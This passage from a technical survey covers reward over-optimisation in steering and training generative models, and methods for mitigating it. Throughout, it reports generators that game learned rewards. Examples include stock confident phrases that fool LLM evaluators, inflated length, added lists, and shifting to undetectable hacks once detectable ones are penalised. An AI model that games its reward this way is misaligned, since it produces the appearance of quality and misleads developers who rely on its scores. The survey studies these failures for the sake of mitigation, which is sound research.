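In the main best-of-n test, each proxy had 44 million parameters. With the minimum or the variance penalty, the gold reward did not decline up to 12,500 candidates, with either clean or noisy labels. With the mean, it did not decline when labels were clean, but it peaked and then fell when they were noisy. At the largest n, ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold reward, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence.

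Coste and colleagues argue that taking the minimum score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. That condition can easily fail for some outputs in a large pool of candidates. If the five models' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would overestimate the reward for about 3% of outputs, or roughly 390 of 12,500 candidates. The minimum would still limit the damage for those outputs, because it would include only the smallest of the five overestimates.

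Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and its final gold reward was much lower.

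The researchers also measured how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the researchers trained the generator on the mean score, but only by about 20% when they added a variance penalty. Training on the mean had moved the generator toward outputs on which the models disagreed more, as one would expect if it was exploiting errors of individual models.

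Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model usually added little. Ensembles also helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the generator, and when there was more preference data. They therefore provided a benefit beyond that of larger models and more data.

Five separate models take about five times as much computation per score as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by putting three scoring layers on one shared network. In reinforcement learning, the shared network reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. Since the scoring layers share nearly all their weights, this similarity may mean that the separate models were not much more diverse.

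### Rejecting uncertain image pipelines

Users of image generators often build pipelines that combine a base model with add-ons, upscalers and editing steps. Gadot, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write such a pipeline for each prompt. Running a complex pipeline can take about a minute, which is too long to do for every training example, so they trained small surrogate models to predict the finished image's preference score from the prompt and pipeline.

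Each surrogate is trained on a different part of the data. The reward is the mean of their predictions if the standard deviation of those predictions is at or below a threshold τ, and zero otherwise. This is stricter than TextNorm, which subtracts a penalty when ImageReward and PickScore disagree. A fixed zero works for reinforcement learning, but it would give gradient guidance no direction away from a rejected output.

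The threshold had a modest effect. On 500 test prompts, the full system's images scored higher on HPSv2 than those of ComfyGen, an earlier system for writing pipelines, 60% of the time. Without the threshold, the figure was 57%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The version without the threshold beat the full system 45% of the time. Versions with one, three and five surrogates beat ComfyGen 55% to 56% of the time.

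The threshold can detect only some kinds of error. The surrogates imitate a learned preference score, so their disagreement shows where they may be imitating it badly. If the preference score itself overrates a kind of image, accurate surrogates will all predict a high score and the threshold will not reject those images. The threshold test could not reliably reveal such errors either, because its judge, HPSv2, is also a learned preference score.

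### Learning the combination from true ratings

With the rules so far, the developer chooses in advance how to combine the scores. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, October 2026) proposed learning the combination from a small set of true ratings. Its method, MARTINI, starts with ordinary outputs of the base model. The developer obtains a true rating for each output, or rankings of small groups, and computes every proxy's score. MARTINI fits a function g that predicts true quality from the proxy scores. Any steering method can then use g as its reward without further true ratings.

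The function that combines the proxy scores can be a weighted sum or a small neural network. Either can give a misleading proxy a negative weight, and a neural network can also lower its prediction when a proxy score becomes suspiciously high. But the function can learn this only from examples. If one output in 10,000 is an exploit, a set of 256 rated outputs has a 2.5% chance of containing one.

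Even with unlimited ratings, the prediction error has a floor. Let s be the list of proxy scores for an output and r* its true quality. Among all outputs with the same scores s, let μ(s) be the average true quality, and let v be the variance of true quality around that average, averaged over all s. Then

E[(g(s) − r*)²] = v + E[(g(s) − μ(s))²].

The first term is the variance in true quality that the proxies do not explain. The second disappears if g predicts μ(s) perfectly, so the first is the floor on the error. If two images have identical scores on every proxy but one is better, no combination of the scores can tell them apart. If the proxies explain 75% of the variance in true quality, the floor is the remaining 25%, and no combination can have a correlation with true quality above √0.75, or about 0.87. Adding a proxy can lower the floor only if it carries new information.

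This error also affects steering. Sargood and colleagues compare the distribution tilted by g with the one tilted by true quality. If both rewards have the same average, the KL divergence between the two distributions at small λ is approximately λ²/2 times the prediction error. The approximation doesn't extend to strong steering, where rare outputs matter most.

### When the best output loses on every proxy

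In one of the paper's examples, the best output scores lower on every proxy than a worse one. Each output is a point (a, b), with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The two proxies and the true quality are

r₁ = −(a + 1)² − b²,

r₂ = −(a − 1)² − b²,

r* = −3(a² + b²) + 2b − 3.

True quality is highest at (0, 1/3), where it is −2.67 and both proxies give −1.11. At (0, 0), true quality is −3, but both proxies give −1. The mean and the minimum therefore rank (0, 0) higher. The variance penalty and the rejection rule do too, since the proxies agree exactly at both points.

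A learned combination would not solve this problem. Both proxies depend on b only through b², so they give (0, −1/3), whose true quality is −4, the same scores as (0, 1/3). The average true quality of these two points is −3.33, so even the best possible prediction from the proxies ranks (0, 0) above both. If all points are equally likely, the proxies leave 45% of the variance in true quality unexplained.

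A more flexible combination can help when no weighted sum of the proxies can represent true quality. In another of the paper's examples, the proxies are the two coordinates u and v, and true quality is |u| − |v|. Sargood and colleagues fitted a weighted sum and a neural network to 400 rated points and used each to steer a generator. The estimated KL divergence from the correct target was 0.60 for the weighted sum and 0.05 for the neural network.

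### What MARTINI achieved

For images, Sargood and colleagues used HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP as proxies and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-VL-Reward, as the gold reward. They steered an ImageNet generator toward text prompts, such as a king penguin standing on the ice, and fitted a separate weighted sum of the proxies for each prompt. The target was the base distribution tilted by the gold reward, and they estimated this distribution by reweighting 8,192 unsteered images.

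The table gives averages over the seven prompts for which this estimate was most reliable. The middle column is the difference between the steered images' average gold reward and the target's. The last column is the distance between the steered and target images in DINOv2's feature space. Lower is better in both columns.

| Reward used for steering | Gap in average gold reward | Distance from the target |
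|---|---|---|
| None | 7.51 | 0.068 |
| Equal weights for all four proxies | 2.73 | 0.060 |
| Best single proxy, chosen with 32 ratings | 2.57 | 0.050 |
| MARTINI with 128 rankings | 1.71 | 0.037 |
| MARTINI with 32 ratings | 1.27 | 0.032 |

MARTINI came closest to the target, but its images did not necessarily have the highest gold reward. Equal weights did better on a measure that rises with gold reward and falls as variety is lost. The researchers also chose each method's guidance strength by comparing its images with the gold-scored target, which a developer without a gold reward could not do. When they included all 19 prompts, MARTINI still had the smallest average distance from the target but no longer the smallest gap in gold reward.

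More feedback did not always improve the images. Increasing the ratings from 32 to 256 made the learned reward more accurate, but the gap in gold reward grew from 1.27 to 2.72. On several prompts, the steered images overshot the target's average reward. Since the reward error had fallen, the worse match must have come from the sampler or the choice of guidance strength.

A text experiment showed more clearly how a single proxy can fail. The gold reward was based on perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict (lower is better). The proxies were two fluency scores, a grammar score and a measure of word variety. Unsteered text had a perplexity of 94.5. At the same guidance strength, steering on the best single proxy raised it to 108.4, weighting the proxies equally gave 95.3, and a weighted sum fitted to 256 ratings lowered it to 84.8. But measured by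 content, text steered with the fitted sum was about three times as far from the target distribution as unsteered text.

In a third experiment, on predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, the true ratings were laboratory measurements. Sargood and colleagues set the weights of five proxies using measured binding strengths for 7,095 complexes, then tested the steered predictions on 186 newer ones. Of these predictions, 64.5% were both accurate and physically valid, compared with 61.8% when steering on physical constraints alone. But the share that were physically valid, whether accurate or not, fell from 98.3% to 91.8%.

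### Treating rewards as separate aims

MARTINI treats every proxy as an imperfect measurement of one true quality, so some combinations are more accurate than others. Other methods treat the rewards as different things a user may want. For instance, a user might want an attractive image that also compresses to a small file, and no rating can establish how much attractiveness to give up for a smaller file.

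Such methods rely on Pareto dominance, where one image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of images that no other image dominates. Any weighted sum of the rewards with positive weights has its maximum on the front, and changing the weights selects different compromises. Discarding dominated images loses nothing if the rewards are separate aims, but if they are proxies for one true quality, the best image may be among those discarded, as in the example with the point (0, 1/3).

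Finding many compromises by steering takes a lot of computation because each set of weights needs its own run. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) reduces this computation by estimating a search direction for each reward separately, then mixing those directions to cover other sets of weights. This works best early in generation, when runs with different weights are still close together. With two rewards at a time, separate weighted runs needed 1.8 to 2.7 times as many reward evaluations as this method to find similarly good sets of compromises.

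In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with CLIP as the only reward. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT, which also measures alignment with the prompt, by 6.2%. Two human-preference rewards, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Ba and colleagues describe this as a conflict between aims. If all four scores are proxies for the same human judgement, the falls in HPS and HP may instead be a sign of over-optimisation.

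Their method, PG-OT, is based on the observation that the highest attainable reward differs between prompts. They argue that a single global target encourages reward hacking on prompts whose images cannot reach it. PG-OT therefore generates 50 images per prompt in advance, finds their Pareto front, and trains the generator to move dominated images toward it. When an AI judge, GPT-4o, detects early signs of damage from one of the weaker rewards, the system drops that reward, returns to an earlier checkpoint, and continues training on ICT and HP, the two rewards that best predicted human choices.

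Ba and colleagues measure how often a new image beats the base model's image on all four rewards at once. The rate was 17.1% for PG-OT, 13.7% for training on HP alone and 13.4% for the best of four weighted sums. This check is stricter than an average, which one inflated score can raise, but it still depends on the training rewards.

Ten people also compared images for 300 prompts. PG-OT won 76% of comparisons against the base model, 61% against the generator trained on HP alone, and 80% against a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards. The weighted-sum generator thus did no better against PG-OT than the base model, and much worse than the HP-only generator. This comparison is indirect, but it suggests that adding weaker rewards to a strong one can cancel the strong one's benefit.

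## Errors that the combined reward models share

In several experiments, researchers optimised a generator against a combination of reward models and true quality still declined. This happened either because every model had learned the same mistake or because none of them measured the aspect of quality that got worse.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

The five proxies of Coste and colleagues all started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this limits an ensemble. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each network into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size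 and task. A pretrain ensemble combines five models from different pretraining runs, and a finetune ensemble combines five from the same run.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The reward models for the first two were trained on human preferences, and those for the third were trained to classify whether one text follows from another.

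On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of the same 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not.

Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared some of each other's errors. When one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a single summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models from the same run, and 1.68 points when scored by models from different runs. Checking with a model from the same run therefore revealed less than half as much of the exaggeration as checking with one from a different run.

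The greater variety among the members of pretrain ensembles improved best-of-n. The table shows how often T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, scored the chosen output higher than one from the unsteered generator. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Reward, 3 billion parameters | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Helpful conversation, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
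| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further and showed the limits of both ensembles. The next table gives T5-XXL's average reward for Reddit summaries as the researchers reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. A lower weight allows more optimisation.

| Reward used in training | Models of 220 million parameters | Models of 3 billion parameters |
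|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 → −1.78 | 0.79 → 1.73 |
| Finetune ensemble | −0.39 → −1.31 | 1.07 → 2.36 |
| Pretrain ensemble | −0.37 → −0.82 | 0.96 → 2.37 |

With the small models, extra optimisation lowered quality whichever reward the researchers used, although the pretrain ensemble lost only a third as much as a single model. With the large models, quality was still rising, but the rise may be overstated because T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the generator moved further from its starting point.

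### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained generators' outputs with the preference data and found five patterns that the ensemble did not prevent. In conversations, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Generators trained on individual members of the ensemble showed the same patterns.

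Some of these habits began as a weak pattern in the data. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and every reward model learned this preference, whatever its seed. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

Optimisation then pushed the outputs far beyond the lengths and styles in the data, where all the models extrapolated in the same direction. An invented example shows why their agreement there is misleading. Suppose a summary improves by one point per sentence up to three sentences and gets worse by one point per sentence after that, but the preference data contain only summaries of up to three sentences. Five reward models learn that each sentence adds 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 points. They score a ten-sentence summary between 9 and 11, while its true quality is −4. The minimum score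 is 9, and the mean minus half the variance is 9.75, so both cautious rules score a ten-sentence summary far above a three-sentence one.

Different pretraining seeds do not help here, because all five models learned a rule that is correct for their training data. The models would need training data that includes some long summaries with human ratings.

### A crowd of evaluators from different developers

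If reward models trained from different seeds still share too many errors, an obvious next step is to combine models from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this with mathematics problems, for which they could measure true quality exactly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without using the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model would answer "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct.

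At first the generator served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the correct answers. When the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or described as the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the generator and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The generator had again learned to produce stock phrases that most of the evaluators treated as signs of a correct solution.

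Because the reward averages logarithms, one firm objection lowers it considerably. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. The stock phrases must therefore have worked on nearly all the evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts compare the weakness to acquiescence bias, the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. A plausible cause is that all four models learned from similar text, in which a confident conclusion usually follows a sound argument.

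A small number of correct answers worked better than extra evaluators. When the researchers included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. When the evaluator has the correct answer, the probability of "yes" for a wrong solution can fall close to zero, which makes the reward strongly negative. On the other problems, all the formulaic solutions receive about the same reward, so those problems have little influence on training.

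### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error shared by every model. Suppose that each model's score for an output is its true quality q plus an error. Let h be any quantity that varies between outputs and averages zero, such as a bonus for confident wording. If true quality were q + h instead, and every model's error were smaller by h, all the scores would be the same. A developer therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the models reward confident wording correctly or too much. That requires outside evidence, such as the correct answers in the GSM8K experiment.

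They also measured how much the errors of real reward models overlap. They estimated that averaging four models removed as much error as averaging about 1.5 models with independent errors would. This may understate the benefit, because they measured the errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model appears as an error shared by all four.

In a separate test, they used reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. Averaging the scores of five models led to a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one model. Taking the minimum score, penalising disagreement or weighting the models by their error correlations did not clearly beat the plain average. The generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the result may not apply to stronger generators.

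In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The agreement on wrong options shows that the models' errors were not independent, though including weak models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

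### Janus-Pro and the defects that no reward measured

Reward models can also fail together because none of them measures a particular defect. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on four different rewards:

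- HPS, which predicts human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- HPS and Grounding DINO together
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers tracked the training rewards and several other scores.

Training on HPS raised HPS and an aesthetic score but lowered the scores for requested objects and for matching the prompt. Shortly after step 1,200, the metrics began to collapse. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the reward used in training but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, a general judge of quality and alignment, did not improve consistently under any reward.

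Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. The detector penalises missing objects and HPS penalises dull images, so each reward covered a weakness of the other. But the images were still oversaturated, as they had been with HPS alone.

Models trained on each of the four rewards also produced images with structural defects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. A detector can still recognise a racket with a bent frame, and an image with vivid colours can still earn a high HPS. If a defect affects neither score, changing how the two are combined cannot correct it.

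The pair did limited damage, however. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images, the pair improved the 7-billion-parameter model in every respect, while HPS alone made its images less realistic and less consistent with the prompt. The last row of the table shows the results with the artefact detector that the researchers developed next.

| Training reward, 7-billion-parameter model | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
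|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

The evidence that the pair failed is therefore mainly the visible defects, and it is unclear how many of them training created. None of the four rewards meaningfully improved a score for freedom from artefacts, but this could simply mean that training left existing defects in place. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after training on imperfect rewards. It found that training created new failures, and that in some settings the gains in proxy reward were concentrated on outputs that a more reliable check rejected.

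Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, also found that a second reward helped only partly. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone, it scored 0.976, but its images often had simplified compositions and missing backgrounds, which GenEval does not check. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes and delayed these shortcuts, but they could still take over with long enough training.

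### The 202 image pairs and ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models detect structural defects. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one to be free of artefacts and the other to contain them.

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
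| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The existing models were right between 39% and 68% of the time, counting a tie as half correct. ORM and Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in about seven pairs out of ten, and in the rest they favoured the clean image roughly three times as often as the flawed one. They overlook most artefacts rather than reward them. MANIQA and the aesthetic score usually favoured the flawed image, so optimising them could make artefacts more common. HPS and DeQA performed close to chance.

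ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the researchers' own detector and was right 80% of the time. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B without retraining. The researchers started with a question about whether the image contained unrealistic artefacts and tested it on about 200 labelled images. A language model then examined the errors and proposed better wording, and the procedure kept the most accurate versions and repeated these steps. The final question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic effects. The reward is the probability that the answer is "no". If any images used to refine the prompt were also among the 202 test pairs, the 80% figure is too high.

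When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the training rewards, realism on WISE rose in every setting for both sizes of Janus-Pro. The aesthetic score fell in most settings, and fell most in those that included HPS. They attribute the loss to less exaggerated colour, which many people might consider an improvement. The realism scores come from GPT-4o, which was not used in training, and are good evidence that the new reward reduced the problem. But ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator optimised for longer could exploit those errors.

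### An audit of failures under a composite reward

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a broad reward and then looked for the failures that remained. The reward combined their preference reward with a checklist of requested content and a checklist of things that should be absent. The second checklist applied only to the roughly 31% of training prompts that called for strict adherence. The best trained version won 64.2% of comparisons with the base model.

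The researchers audited 205 of its failures and found two recurring patterns. The generator added garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also replaced requested styles with photographic realism, for example when a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow.

The composition of the reward helps explain both. The first checklist covers only requested content, so meaningless letters on a napkin do not affect it. It includes a question about style, but a typical prompt has about 17 questions, so missing the style lowers that score by only about 6%. A higher preference reward could easily offset this loss.

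Ban and colleagues wrote a detector for each pattern. One uses a vision-language model to check the image for garbled text. The other compares the image with one that the base model made for the same prompt to determine which looks more photographic, since it is hard to say how photographic a single image should be. Each detector applies only to prompts for which its pattern would be a fault.

The detectors work as vetoes. If one finds a fault, it sets a positive preference reward to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. An image without faults gets no extra reward. Adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward as a bonus gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore as the preference reward, the win rates were 41.9% for the bonus and 57.1% for the veto. A veto only removes the gain from a known exploit, so it doesn't give the generator a new score to exploit,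 as a bonus does.

The veto did not raise the overall win rate above the previous 64.2%. Out of 1,000 test prompts, the version without detectors clearly lost to the base model on 204 and the version with detectors on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups, so 112 of the earlier losses disappeared and 142 new ones appeared. Clean text accounted for 9% of the new version's wins, up from 3%, which suggests the text detector worked as intended.

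This pattern fits the idea that the detectors moved the problem, but does not prove it. The researchers trained each version only once, and two runs with identical rewards would also fail on somewhat different prompts.

The researchers then averaged the weights of the two versions, which raised the win rate to 66.0%. The merged generator beat the base model on 56% of the prompts that only the version without detectors had lost, and on 40% of those that only the version with detectors had lost. In the public votes on Arena, it scored 12 points more than the version without detectors, which is within the reported margin of 13 points.

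### Whether a targeted reward removes the problem

A targeted reward can penalise only the faults it detects. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising detectable reward hacks led models to settle on a high rate of undetectable ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) therefore kept looking for new exploits throughout training.

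The Dynalize method works on language models. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards, looks for undesirable patterns among the high-scoring ones and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list and subtracts half a point for each penalty that applies. The system removes a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

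The researchers tested this on counselling conversations and short stories and measured quality with outside benchmarks. With the reward model alone, the counselling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 56.0. With Dynalize, the counselling score fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.84, and the story score fell from 62.1 to 60.8. The new penalties raised both peaks and reduced the later declines, but did not eliminate them.

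The exploits were often trivial habits that became harmful through repetition. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, replies beginning with "Okay" became just as common at first, until a penalty covering them was added to the list.

During the counselling run, the system wrote 20 penalties. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones continued at low rates until the end. New habits kept appearing, so the list tended to grow. Even so, by the end an average reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits, compared with more than four without penalties.

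Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by retraining it on the habits they had found. Optimising against the retrained model still led to reward hacking, and adding penalties during training still improved the results.

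## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

Penalties and vetoes address only exploits that someone has already found, so developers also limit how strongly they optimise the reward. Damping and tempering also weaken guidance, but they do so to correct sampler error. The limits here are meant to reduce the effect of errors in the reward, and setting them requires some knowledge of true quality.

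Proxy scores alone do not provide that knowledge. In the earlier exploit example, the best number of candidates was about 50 because each exploit had a true quality of −5. If exploits had a true quality of 5 instead, more candidates would always help, but every proxy score would stay the same, so telling the two cases apart requires true ratings.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and then picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability

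exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ).

The soft selection that helped the simulated robots was a version of this rule. As β grows, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed β, the outputs approach the tilted distribution with λ = β as n grows, which limits how much adding candidates can increase the optimisation.

The rule can fail when exploits score far above everything else. With 1,000 candidates in the exploit example, standard best-of-n has an expected true quality of 0.43, and no value of β improves on that. A β small enough to keep one exploit from outweighing about 99 good outputs also leaves most of the probability on the roughly 900 ordinary ones.

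Replacing each score with its percentile solves this problem. The percentiles are 0.9009 for ordinary outputs, 0.9999 for good ones and 1 for exploits, so an exploit is barely more likely to be chosen than any single good output. With β = 100, the expected true quality rises to 0.99. Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to percentiles before tuning β.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with only one, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more candidate than that number, and keeps the candidate with the highest proxy reward. Averaging the best-of-n density nuⁿ⁻¹ over the random n gives

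(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)),

where u is the proxy percentile. This is close to an exponential in u, so the method almost reproduces tilting by percentile. At the same average proxy percentile, its KL divergence from the base model exceeds the smallest possible value by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore try many guidance strengths by changing μ, without fine-tuning a new model for each.

Best-of-Poisson protects against over-optimisation only through the choice of μ. It makes an output at the very top of the ranking μ + 1 times as likely as under the base model, as does ordinary best-of-n with the same average number of candidates. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, true quality eventually fell under both methods.

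HedgeTune makes that choice, or the equivalent one for n or β. It needs a set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true rating, which could come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every output. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how expected true quality changes as the setting increases, and searches for the value at which the change is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

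∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where Q(u) is the average true quality at percentile u. The factor 1 + n log u is positive only above the percentile exp(−1/n). At n = 100, HedgeTune therefore weighs the quality of the top 1% of outputs against the quality of those below. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the β at which true quality and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the outputs that the method selects. Beyond that point, selecting still higher scores no longer improves quality.

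Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates.

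They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak of each curve where best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson over-optimised. Some proxies matched the gold reward so poorly that the best setting was β = 0, which leaves the base model unchanged.

Both experiments had far more true ratings than most developers could afford. With 1,000 rated outputs in the exploit example, there is a 90% chance that none is an exploit. In that case, true quality would appear to rise steadily with the proxy, and HedgeTune would not find a point at which to stop. The method also assumes that the quality curve turns only once, which is not always true.

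### A penalty on poorly covered outputs

Another approach keeps n large but limits how much extra probability a high score can give to a rare output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this by replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

½ E_p[(q(x)/p(x) − 1)²],

where p is the base distribution and q the steered one. Suppose a sampler raises an output's probability from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 50. A reward model has usually seen few outputs of such a rare kind, so its score for them is the least trustworthy.

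With η as the weight of the penalty, the best steered distribution is

q(x) = p(x) max(0, (r(x) − c)/η),

where the cut-off c makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's weight now grows in proportion to its score above c instead of exponentially. To sample from this distribution, Huang and colleagues draw n candidates and use their scores to estimate c. They then go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted. If they accept none, they return one more sample from the base model.

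Applying the formula to the exploit example gives these results for a very large n.

| Penalty weight η | Share of exploits | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 3.1% | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 30.1% | 1.90 | −0.80 |

At η = 0.1, the penalty does slightly better than best-of-n with the optimal n (0.96), and adding candidates does not reduce true quality. But true quality still rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, so the developer has to tune η instead of n.

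The theory has the same limitation. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on outputs of the base model. Let C measure how well the base model covers the good outputs: it is the average, over the outputs of a better generator, of how many times more likely that generator makes them than the base model does. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to come closer to the better generator's true quality than about √(Cε²). Up to constant factors, their method falls short by at most

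√(Cε²) + ηC + ε²/η.

This bound does not grow with n, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-n includes a term proportional to ε√n. The first bound is smallest when η is about ε/√C. Both ε and C depend on true quality, so a developer can't calculate this η from the proxy.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and chemistry questions, with four reward models and 8,192 candidates. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the penalty raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the penalty by 12.4%. The penalty had the higher average in eight of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The reported results also use the best η for each combination. Huang and colleagues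 note that best-of-n should already be close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

### KL penalties and early stopping in training

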